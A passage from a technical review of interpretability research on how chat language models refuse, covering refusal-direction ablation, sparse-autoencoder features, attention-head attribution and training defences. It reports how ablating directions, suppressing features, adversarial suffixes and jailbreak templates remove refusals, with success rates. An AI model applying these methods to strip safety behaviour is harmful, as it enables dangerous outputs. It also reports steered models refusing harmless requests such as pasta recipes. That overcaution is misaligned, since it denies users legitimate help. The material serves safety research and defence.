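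The autoencoders are also least reliable on begin-of-text activations, because He and colleagues excluded these from training, and so did *Gemma Scope*. A feature that becomes active there may not correspond to anything the model uses.

For Llama, then, the ablation most likely pushed activations at the first position outside their usual range, and the silent features activated partly in response. This doesn't explain why the replies became harmful, since damage alone would more often produce nonsense. Removing the active features probably caused most of that change. The explanation is also weaker for Gemma, where most of the activity was at other positions.

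### Do the silent features push towards refusal?

The random-feature control in the table makes it unlikely that removing just any large group of features would produce harmful replies. But Prakash and colleagues drew the random features from the active ones, so the control does not test the silent ones. Ablating the active critical features together with random silent features would be more informative, as would counting how many silent features become active when random active features are removed.

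A steering test forced the silent features to positive values on the begin-of-text token while the models answered harmless requests. At moderate values, Gemma called meditation illegal and declined to discuss it, and at higher values it refused to explain how to make pasta. Llama mostly began repeating words, with an occasional "no". The Gemma result suggests that these features can push towards refusal, but, as with Mueller's suggestion of forcing inactive components on, it doesn't show that they do so at the strengths they reach after an ablation. The test also didn't include a comparison with forcing random features on.

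The features' labels offer little support either. About 31% of the silent Llama features have descriptions concerning punctuation or programming syntax. A language model wrote these descriptions, which may be poor, after seeing the texts on which each feature is most active. When three annotators judged which kinds of harm a sample of features concerned, their labels agreed with the features' measured activity only 13% of the time. Still, if a feature responds to commas in ordinary text, its reactivation is weak evidence of a dedicated backup for refusal.

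Ablating the critical features also damaged Llama more broadly, raising its average loss on a general text collection from 2.46 to 3.35, whereas directional ablation left it at 2.46. Gemma's loss rose much less, from 3.40 to 3.55.

### What the autoencoder can hide or create

A feature is silent when the autoencoder sets its strength to zero, but the corresponding signal may still be present. Both sets of autoencoders apply a threshold to each feature and discard any value below it. A feature just under its threshold can therefore appear to switch on after a small change in its input.

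The threshold can also make a counterweight, Ahmad and colleagues' term for fixed opposition, look like a backup. Suppose a feature's raw value is −2 in the intact model, −0.5 when the primary features are at half strength, and 1 when they are gone. The raw value rises linearly, but the autoencoder outputs 0, 0 and 1.

The silent features are unlikely to become active merely because of how the autoencoders select features. He and colleagues trained autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, so removing one could have made room for another. After training, they replaced this rule with a threshold so that one feature's activity would not depend on the strength of the others.

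The count of silent features also depends on which autoencoder a researcher uses. Prakash and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 30% of features recur when the same autoencoder is trained again from a different random start. Delisle and Tan found higher overall rates, between 47% and 63% for the models they examined most closely. Among the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage, 56% recurred in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in Gemma-2-2B. Delisle and Tan trained their own autoencoders and included the first position, so their figures may not carry over to Llama Scope. If a second autoencoder divided the same signal into fewer features, some of the apparent redundancy would come from the first autoencoder, not the language model.

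Prakash and colleagues' ablation also keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Part of the refusal signal may survive in that remainder and may then activate previously silent features in the autoencoders of later layers. This would look like compensation even if no later layer had computed anything new.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful next step would be to repeat the ablation without changing the begin-of-text position. If refusal still returned when the silent features were left free to activate, the compensation would be happening at positions where the model has access to the request. If the silent features no longer mattered, the Llama result would be due to a disturbed first token. Replacing activations with those from a matched harmless request, instead of zeroing them, would also keep them closer to normal.

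The researcher could tell backups from counterweights in the same experiment by weakening the active features in steps and recording the silent features' values before the threshold is applied. Repeating the run with a second autoencoder would show whether the same directions respond.

### Other decompositions of refusal into features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same two models. They excluded the begin-of-text token, arguing that high scores there were probably noise because the token comes before any harmful content. For each prompt, they selected 20 features that were similar to the refusal direction and had a large estimated effect on the first token of the reply. Intervening on these 20 features was enough to elicit harmful replies from both models.

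This result may not show that silent features are unnecessary, because the intervention was stronger than an ablation. Yeo and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by −1 in Llama and −3 in Gemma, which changes it two and four times as much, respectively, as setting it to zero. A change that large could overwhelm any backup. They also acknowledge that a set of 20 features may omit relevant ones.

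Their main finding is that the refusal features shared across all seven kinds of harm they tested depend on features specific to one kind, such as violence. Reversing the harm-specific features reduced the activity of the shared ones by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they reversed a random set 100 times as large. Frank's amplifiers depend on the gate in much the same way. Prakash and colleagues also found a similar dependence in Llama, where ablating the features from the last stage of their search switched off 12% of the active features found earlier and weakened the rest by 81%. Losing one group of refusal features therefore often weakens others, even if some silent ones become active.

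Features that make up a refusal direction can also have different roles. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines how Qwen3-1.7B declines factual questions it can't answer, typically with a reply that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff". An autoencoder split the direction associated with these refusals into several features for hedging, politeness, official language and apology. Only one of them, feature 2191, produces the opening token. Pushing the model's activation along that feature's direction changed the first token to a refusal opening on all 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but pushing it produced no apologies.

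Only about a third of the replies with a changed opening became refusals, and Kazei got the same share by forcing the opening words. Prakash and colleagues' pruning relies on the probability of "I", so a feature may pass their test because it helps produce that token, yet have little influence on whether the model refuses. They chose candidates by similarity to the refusal direction, which doesn't guarantee a causal role either.

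Kazei's experiment doesn't test for backup features, because it adds a feature's direction and never removes one. The autoencoder accounts for only half the variance at the layer studied, so other features could also produce the opening. Kazei also doesn't establish whether declining a factual question uses the same direction as refusing a harmful request.

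## Why removing one direction works where removing one head does not

Ablating a single head or feature seldom stops a chat model from refusing, but removing a single direction from its residual stream usually does. Arditi and colleagues, who established this, had first used interchange and related methods to look for a refusal circuit of heads and neurons. They describe that search in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 post that previewed their paper. They found the circuit's rough outlines but gained little insight from them, and moved on to directions. In a footnote, they suggest one reason, which is that safety training seems to adjust a model's existing circuits more than it builds new ones, so there may be no separate refusal circuit to find.

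### The refusal direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, which gave many candidate directions for each model. They then chose one direction using 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions that they had not used to compute the candidates. The chosen direction had to reduce refusal when they ablated it and cause refusal when they added it, and otherwise change the model's behaviour as little as possible.

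Searching many candidate directions favours one that does well on the selection set by chance, but Arditi and colleagues measured the final effects on other requests. The search still limits their claim, and they call the paper an existence proof for such a direction rather than a careful study of how best to find it.

The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction, refusals fell and a separate classifier found unsafe content in the replies. They also tested 100 harmless instructions that the models normally answer. When they added the direction to the residual stream at one layer, the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

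Llama-2 models didn't need the direction to respond safely to most harmful requests if they had instructions to do so. Their default system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, contains explicit safety guidelines. With this prompt in place and the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of 159 requests from HarmBench, another standard set, and Llama-2 70B to 4.4%. Without the prompt, the figures were 79.9% and 62.9%. The Qwen models, whose system prompt is minimal, behaved much the same with and without it. Further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the content of the prompt doesn't fully explain the difference. The rates above count only harmful answers, so some of the other replies may have been evasive or useless instead of refusals.

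Arditi and colleagues also checked whether removing the direction damaged the models in other ways. Scores barely changed on three benchmarks covering knowledge, science questions and school mathematics. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 79.9% before the removal. Except in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, nearly every score on the full set of benchmarks stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Its questions cover topics such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

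Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found more damage in one model with a narrower test, which asked three chat models for 48 moral judgements before and after removing the refusal direction. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 75% to 60.4%, whereas removing random directions of the same size left it at about 74.7%. Removal at half strength lowered accuracy by 8.3 points while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. The accuracy of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B changed no more than random removals would explain. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction is among the directions along which activations vary least, which may be why removing it disturbs little else.

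Arditi and colleagues list further limits. Their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They use several measures of a chat model's coherence because they consider every available one flawed in some way. They also don't know what the direction represents, and say it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In the earlier post, they say they don't fully understand how the model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how it turns the direction into a written refusal.

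### Many writers and one channel

A model can depend entirely on one direction while depending very little on any one head. Let aᵢ = cᵢ · d be the amount that component i writes along the refusal direction d. The residual stream is the sum of all component outputs, so the signal along the direction is also a sum:

x · d = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Suppose that twenty heads write 0.5 each, nothing else writes along d, and the model refuses if the signal is at least 3.

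| What the researcher removes | Signal along d | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | Refusal |
| One head | 9.5 | Refusal |
| Ten heads | 5 | Refusal |
| Fourteen heads | 3 | Refusal |
| Fifteen heads | 2.5 | Compliance |
| The direction | 0 | Compliance |

Directional ablation sets x · d to zero however many heads wrote the signal, so it measures how much the model depends on the total. Removing heads one at a time measures only each head's share, which is 5% here, and the model has a large enough surplus to lose that much with little effect.

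Removing the direction also disturbs the model less than removing enough heads to have the same effect. Each head writes in other directions too, and head ablation deletes all of its output. Suppose each head's output has length 2, with a component of 0.5 along d, and the remaining parts of the outputs are at right angles to one another. Each remaining part has squared length 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, so removing fifteen heads shifts the residual stream by √(15 · 3.75) = 7.5 in directions unrelated to refusal, in addition to removing 7.5 along d. Directional ablation removes 10 along d and changes nothing else at that point. This may be why Zhou and colleagues sometimes got meaningless text after removing several heads, while Arditi and colleagues could remove a direction without much loss of capability.

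The algebra shows that removing one direction can work even when removing one head does not, but it does not show that the heads' contributions simply add. Backup heads could produce the same pattern. Suppose head A writes 10 along d, and head B writes 10 along d only when A is missing. Removing either head leaves a signal of 10, but removing d leaves 0, because directional ablation also deletes whatever a backup writes along d. It would not delete compensation along another direction. So when refusal disappears, whatever later components did in response either acted through d or was too weak to restore refusal.

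Examining the intact model can distinguish the two accounts. If there is a primary head and a backup, the primary head supplies most of the signal before any ablation, whereas with many writers the signal is already spread across them.

### Which components write the direction

A component's contribution to the signal, aᵢ, is easy to compute from one ordinary run. Arditi and colleagues computed it for the smallest Qwen model and examined the eight heads that wrote most along the direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction. When an adversarial suffix, a seemingly meaningless string that makes the model comply, was appended, the heads attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along the direction. The signal fell to about its level on harmless requests. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. The adversarial suffix reduced many heads' contributions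 at once, which a single-head ablation cannot do. The analysis covers one model and one suffix.

Reblitz-Richardson ranked the attention heads in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by how specifically they write along the refusal direction at the last token before the reply. The top head, 16.23, accounted for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. One of the top ten, head 15.15, wrote against refusal. MLP layers supplied about 38% of what the model writes along the direction at that token. If the toy model's signal of 10 were split the same way, removing every attention head would leave 3.8, still enough for a refusal, assuming the MLP layers' output did not change.

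These shares depend on a correction for the model's architecture. OLMo-3 normalises the output of its heads and MLP layers before adding it to the residual stream. Ignoring this step made the contributions add up to about three times the actual signal and put the MLP share at 23%. With the correction, they add up to 0.9999 of the signal. The top ten heads lie between layers 11 and 16. The direction comes from layer 16, so the count can't include anything that later layers write.

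The head results fit the idea that many heads write to the refusal direction better than the idea that one dominant head has dormant backups. But attribution measures what heads write, not what would happen without them, and Reblitz-Richardson did not remove the 67 heads to see whether OLMo-3 stopped refusing.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed some of the components that write to the refusal direction. They wanted to know whether a model refuses unanswerable questions and harmful requests by the same means, which Kazei's study of factual refusals left open. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional character's phone number, and another asks for something it shouldn't reveal, such as a private person's number. The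 other two are acceptable counterparts to these. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the mean activation on the acceptable prompts from the mean on the refused ones to get a direction.

At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a similarity near 0. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them. These projections follow from the similarities, so they aren't separate evidence. For two unit vectors with cosine s, the projection is √((1 + s)/2), which gives 0.92 for 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79.

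They then ablated the five heads that wrote most along this common direction in each of three models that they had fine-tuned to make both kinds of refusal. This reduced the signal more than ablating random heads did. Copying these heads' outputs into runs on acceptable prompts raised the signal. In the Llama and Qwen models, these heads were mostly in the last fifth of the layers, but in Gemma they were spread across early and middle layers.

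Son and colleagues selected the heads for writing along the common direction, so removing them should lower the signal there unless other components make up for the loss. They measured this signal, not the written replies, so the test doesn't show whether removing five heads is enough to change a refusal. Their more useful finding for the many-writers account is that most heads contribute little to either kind of refusal, and heads that contribute strongly to one tend to contribute to the other. Different reasons for refusing can therefore use the same channel, although other heads write mainly for one kind.

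### Why it matters that the edit acts everywhere

Arditi and colleagues remove the direction at every layer and token position, so no later component can write the signal back. An edit at one layer doesn't prevent this. Suppose ten of the twenty heads come before the edited layer and ten after it. The edit erases the 5 written so far, and the later heads then write another 5, so the model still refuses. If the later heads write only when they detect the earlier signal, they write nothing and the model complies. An edit at the final layer would erase the whole signal, but a middle layer could already have read it and increased the logit of "I" directly. The result of a one-layer edit therefore depends on where the model writes and reads the signal. Adding the direction is less sensitive to this, since a signal added at one layer remains in the stream unless something later opposes it.

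The evidence on single layers is contradictory. Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction from OLMo-3's residual stream after layer 16, at every position, and the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The edit turned 33 compliant replies into refusals and 17 refusals into compliant replies. Erasing any of five random directions changed no decisions, so the refusal direction does matter at that layer, even though removing it there didn't remove refusal.

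Later layers rewriting the signal could explain why most refusals survived, but not why new ones appeared. The new refusals may have appeared because zero is not a neutral value for this signal. If the signal is negative on requests that OLMo-3 answers, setting it to zero moves those requests towards refusal. Setting the signal to its average on harmless requests instead would test this.

In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson stopped the attention heads and MLP of one layer from writing along the direction and left the signal from other layers in place. Refusals of held-out harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. He treats the two interventions as different instruments and does not explain why the apparently narrower one worked better. If many layers write the signal, this intervention should be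 the weaker one, and a single layer should not be able to supply nearly the whole signal in two models. Either that account is incomplete for OLMo-3 and Qwen, or the edit affected more than its description indicates.

Foo and Lee's one-layer ablations on audio models also had mixed effects on the written replies. No study in this group compares a one-layer edit with an edit at every layer using the same direction, model and requests. Such a comparison would show how much of the effect depends on stopping later layers from restoring the signal.

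### Where one direction fails, and the coherence check

GPT-OSS-20B is an open reasoning model from OpenAI that writes a chain of thought before answering. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the model's refusal direction at three places and tested each estimate on varied requests that he had not used to make it.

| Where he estimated the direction | Effect on held-out refusals |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 4% changed, with coherent text |
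| Last token of the chain of thought | None changed |
| Average over the chain of thought | 88% disappeared, but only because the text became incoherent |

A search for refusal phrases would count the last row as a success because its garbled text contains none. Reblitz-Richardson excludes such replies with a coherence filter and concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model.

*INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against removal of the refusal direction, distinguishes the possible outcomes by having a language model answer three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts to answer the request. A different classifier scores harm, so an error by one model doesn't affect both verdicts. The table applies the three questions to four typical replies to a harmful request and compares the results with those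 of a phrase search.

| Reply | Phrase search | Refuses? | Coherent? | Direct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | Refusal | Yes | Yes | No |
| A polite change of subject | Non-refusal | No | Yes | No |
| The same few words repeated | Non-refusal | No | No | No |
| The requested material | Non-refusal | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last reply shows that an ablation has made the model comply, but the phrase search puts it in the same category as a reply that changes the subject and one that breaks down.

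An ablation can change the form of a refusal while the model still withholds the answer. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, one ablation on self-referential prompts lowered explicit refusals from 65% to 40% but raised deflections from 35% to 50%, so the share of responses that did neither grew by only 10 points. Similarly, the 17 new "compliances" in Reblitz-Richardson's one-layer experiment on OLMo-3 were all coherent, but they began with agreement and then redirected the user. The edit may therefore not have produced a single direct answer to a harmful request.

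Capability benchmarks don't replace this check. A model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still produce broken text on the requests it used to refuse, because an intervention may push activations furthest from their usual range on those requests.

The GPT-OSS result conflicts with *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which ablated a single direction in the same model and tested the ablation on 487 held-out prompts. The refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 7.0% with a direction from the end of the prompt, and to 3.5% with one from the chain of thought. It also fell sharply in the three other reasoning models the study tested.

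Garbled text probably doesn't explain the drop in GPT-OSS's refusal rate. The study classes a reply as a refusal if its harmfulness score is below 0.4, and it gives unfinished replies a score of 0. Garbled replies would therefore tend to count as refusals and keep the rate high. The two studies differ in how they chose layers, which prompts they used to estimate the direction and how they scored replies, and any of these could matter. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't specify how many layers his GPT-OSS ablation covered. If it covered only one, that alone might explain the failure. The safest reading is that one direction can remove most refusals in GPT-OSS-20B under some choices and almost none under others, so a failed ablation doesn't prove that no such direction exists.

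### Training that changes how concentrated refusal is

If refusal depends on a single channel because of how developers train it, different training should change how easily removing one direction disables refusal. Labunets (2026) tested this on a small model, OLMo-2 1B, in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. Most refusals in training data begin the same way. Training raises the probability of that opening on every harmful request, and each update pushes the activations in nearly the same direction. Labunets found that the updates from the first token of the refusals account for the refusal direction.

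He measures concentration by stable rank. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of a set of changes along its main directions, starting with the largest, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the changes lie along one direction and 4 if they are spread equally over four. Labunets found that training on refusals with varied openings can raise the stable rank of both the training updates and the changes in activations, and makes refusal harder to remove by ablating a vector. The evidence comes from one small model and synthetic training runs, so it shows a possible way to harden a model, but commercial models may not respond to the same degree.

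Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while its hidden activations are perturbed. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that this made the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts more concentrated. The first two components accounted for about 74% of the variance, and the first alone for more than 54%. In the original model and in one with ordinary adversarial training, the first component accounted for between 44% and 49%, and the second for less than 5%.

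Stable rank is the inverse of the first component's share of the variance, which makes it at most 1.85 after latent adversarial training, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 in the other two models. By this measure, latent adversarial training made refusal less spread out. But the second component grew from under 5% of the variance to about 20%, so ablating one direction now leaves one large component instead of many small ones. Whether the ablation works depends largely on whether what remains can still produce a refusal, and this can't be determined from variance or a low stable rank alone.

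Two other methods train the model to refuse without its usual direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes DeepRefusal, which ablates the refusal direction at random during training, so that the model has to rebuild its refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that ablates the existing direction while training new refusal mechanisms. Both resemble the natural dropout that McGrath and colleagues proposed as a reason for self-repair, except that the ablation is deliberate and targets one direction. If the methods work, they show that training under ablation can make refusal redundant, but not that ordinary training does so in this way.

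A model could satisfy such training by refusing everything, so both papers control for this. *Fail-Closed Alignment* mixes 5,000 harmful prompts with ordinary instructions and with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and uses the model's own replies from before training as the example answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* tested DeepRefusal on 200 prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals. DeepRefusal refused more of them than CircuitBreaker, an earlier defence. The paper attributes this to CircuitBreaker partly giving up refusal and suppressing harmful answers instead.

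Training a model with its original refusal direction ablated rewards it for refusing without that direction. The new mechanism it learns could always be active, or it could be a backup that activates only when the original direction is missing. Recording the mechanism's activity before and after ablation would distinguish the two.

Some models may have more than one usable refusal direction even without such training, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts a separate direction for each set of prompts it tests. In any model with a second usable direction, removing the original could leave refusal intact, even though the original carries most of the signal.

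## Does one-direction removal show that refusal is a simple mechanism?

Removing one direction from the residual stream stops most of the tested chat models from refusing, so it is tempting to think that refusal itself must be simple. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* describes this as the implicit picture behind the work of Arditi and colleagues: one direction, one mechanism. Written out, the argument goes like this:

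1. Removing one direction from the residual stream stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless ones.
2. Refusal therefore depends on one quantity, the strength of the signal along that direction.
3. If a behaviour depends on one quantity, a simple mechanism computes it.

How plausible it is that a simple mechanism computes refusal depends on what "simple" means. The mechanism may use few dimensions, with its signal in only one or a few directions. It may use few components, such as a handful of attention heads and MLP layers. Or it may be a short computation, with few steps between processing the request and triggering a refusal. A mechanism can have any one of these properties without the others.

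Removing or adding the refusal direction doesn't show whether the mechanism behind refusal is simple. The two experiments are like cutting the single wire from a fire alarm's control panel to its bell, which keeps the bell silent during a fire, and putting a voltage on that wire, which rings the bell without a fire. The panel may take signals from two hundred sensors and follow a long list of rules, such as ignoring smoke in the kitchen at lunchtime unless a heat sensor also responds. The experiments would have the same results if one sensor were wired straight to the bell.

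A bottleneck therefore shows how many dimensions carry the refusal signal at one point in the model, but not how the model produces that signal. If "simple" means few components or a short computation, finding a single direction doesn't show that the mechanism is simple. Refusal could still be simple in those ways, but other experiments would have to show it. The evidence so far suggests that refusal involves many components, since dozens of heads write along the refusal direction in OLMo-3.

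### Many directions pass the same tests

Arditi and colleagues chose one direction from many candidates based on its effect on refusal, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* follows the same procedure. This procedure returns one direction no matter how many would have worked, so it can't show that only one works.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating the resulting directions did less damage than ablating the difference between mean activations. On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods on which Arditi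 and colleagues also saw losses, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 when intact, 47.8 without the mean-difference direction and 51.4 without the optimised one. Part of what the mean difference captures is therefore not needed for refusal.

The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. A cone of dimension N contains every direction of the form

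r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

where b₁ to b_N are unit vectors at right angles to one another. They optimised these vectors, drew 256 directions at random from each cone and ablated each one separately. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. The least effective directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in small models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell off markedly above four dimensions.

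There is thus no unique refusal direction. But refusal could still depend on one quantity, as a small example shows. Let d₁ and d₂ be unit vectors at right angles to each other, and suppose a later layer adds the signals along them and refuses if the total exceeds 6. A harmful request produces 5 along each, so the total is 10. Now ablate a direction r that lies between them, at an angle θ from d₁. The total becomes

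10 − 5(cos θ + sin θ)² = 5(1 − sin 2θ)

The result is 5 if r is d₁ or d₂ and 0 if r lies halfway between them. It stays below 6 across this range, so the model complies whichever of these directions the researcher removes. If the researcher instead adds a vector of length 10 along any of these directions to a harmless request with no signal, the total is at least 10 and the model refuses. The directions from d₁ to d₂ form a two-dimensional cone, although the model's decision depends on a single sum.

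By the same arithmetic, directions at the edges of larger cones should work less well. If five directions carry 2 each, removing one leaves 8, so for every direction in the cone to work, the model must stop refusing after losing a fifth of its signal. This fits Wollschläger and colleagues' observation that the basis vectors, which form the boundary of the cone, tend to fail first.

They also report evidence that different directions complement one another. In Gemma 2 2B, they sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With few samples, this worked better than ablating a single direction and drawing the same number of random replies. With many samples, randomness in the replies mattered more than the choice of direction. A single mechanism that adds up contributions along several directions can also produce this pattern. If a request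 contributes 9 along d₁ and 1 along d₂, removing d₁ leaves 1 and the model complies, but removing d₂ leaves 9 and the model refuses. For another request, the contributions may be reversed.

The training method could make the directions more alike than the model requires. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target answers by ablating the mean-difference direction, then optimised every new direction to reproduce those answers. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may prevent the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

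### Orthogonal directions and independent ones

Two directions at right angles might seem to act separately. If r and v are unit vectors with r · v = 0, then ablating v leaves the signal along r unchanged:

r · x′ = r · (x − (x · v) v) = r · x − (x · v)(r · v) = r · x

Ablating a direction v leaves the component along an orthogonal direction r unchanged at the point of the edit. Later layers, however, take the edited activations as input, and they may write less along r because the signal along v is missing. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the mean-difference direction and ablated each one separately. They measured how strongly the last-token activations aligned with the other direction on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction weakened alignment with the other in later layers. A cosine of 0 between two directions is therefore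 poor evidence that they belong to separate mechanisms.

They propose a stricter condition, representational independence. With x_l for the activation at layer l, two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x_l, r) is the same with and without v ablated, and cos(x_l, v) is the same with and without r ablated.

They added a penalty for any change in these cosines and ran the search repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be independent of the mean-difference direction and all those found earlier. Several directions met this condition and removed refusal more often than random vectors did. Later directions were less successful, which could mean that the model has few independent directions or that the optimisation had become harder.

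In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more independent directions together produced more harmful replies than ablating the single mean-difference direction, although the gains levelled off as more directions were added. Ablating several mean-difference directions from different layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. In the example with one sum, d₁ and d₂ need not influence each other, and removing both takes away more than removing either, so signals that arise independently can still feed into one decision. A better test would compare the joint ablation with the best single direction. If refusal depends on one sum, ablating the direction that the model reads removes all of it, and no group of directions can do better. The greater effect of ablating four directions shows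 only that the mean-difference direction is not the one the model reads, which the results on TruthfulQA already suggested.

The independence condition also excludes backups, because a backup's cosine similarity with the activations rises after the ablation and the search penalises any change in it. The number of independent directions therefore doesn't measure how much redundancy a model has.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether input text can affect the first independent direction by optimising adversarial suffixes partly to suppress it. The suffixes lowered the signal along the direction, which shows that input text can affect it, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

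### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for safety directions without choosing them for their effect on refusal. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct additional training to refuse jailbreaks, prompts that people design to get around a model's refusals. The average harmfulness score of its replies to such prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to the activations afterwards:

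x_after ≈ W x_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. They split W − I into orthogonal directions and ranked them by size. When they trained the model on example refusals, a single direction accounted for the measured change in the first ten layers. The number of directions needed rose to a peak around layer 20 and returned to one at the final layer. When they trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, the number kept growing through the final layer. Both kinds of training could produce refusals, so the number of directions depends partly on how developers teach a model to refuse.

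The largest direction behaves much like the refusal direction. Removing the one from layer 25 left the trained model unable to refuse. The smaller directions respond to features of particular jailbreaks. One in layer 14 activates on "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical" and is associated with a weaker signal along the largest direction. Another responds to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and is associated with a stronger signal. A third responds to prompts that describe an imaginary scenario and also demand that the reply begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Removing this third direction stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but didn't affect its refusals of the others.

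Pan and colleagues also suppressed most of the smaller directions while leaving the dominant one alone. The signal along the dominant direction changed, and the model refused less. Their experiments support the view that refusal depends on a dominant direction and that a more complicated set of signals feeds into it.

In the early layers, each direction drew on several directions from the layer before. After layer 15 of 32, each mainly continued the corresponding direction from the layer before. Predictions of refusal from the activations stopped getting more accurate at about that depth, but their confidence kept growing. About half the model's layers come before the decision to refuse settles, so computing it could take many steps, although some of those layers may do nothing relevant.

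The experiment covers only what the extra training changed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already recognise and refuse many harmful requests, and Pan and colleagues point out that existing abilities may not appear in the difference between the model before and after that training.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

If a single direction carries the decision to refuse, there should be signs of other processing before it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found such a sign in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. The study compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last of the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after it. Deleting the fixed tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the tendency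 to refuse therefore forms after the model has read the whole request.

The most informative prompts are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. When the models answered harmful requests, their activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for harmful requests that they refused, but their activations at the end of the fixed tokens resembled those for harmless requests that they answered. Harmless requests that the models refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the first position therefore mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second mainly reflect whether the model will refuse it.

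Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine between them is only about 0.1, yet adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the most effective layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals.

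One experiment separated the harmfulness and refusal directions with a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for different words. Each request was followed by a question asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. On a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 switch to "Certainly", as if it now judged the request harmful, while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. If the two directions were versions of the same signal, they should have moved the answer the same way.

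The researchers also tested whether the harmfulness signal remains when a model stops refusing. They used it to classify prompts that had jailbroken each model. The table gives the share that the signal still marked as harmful.

| Model | Adversarial suffixes | Jailbreak templates | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
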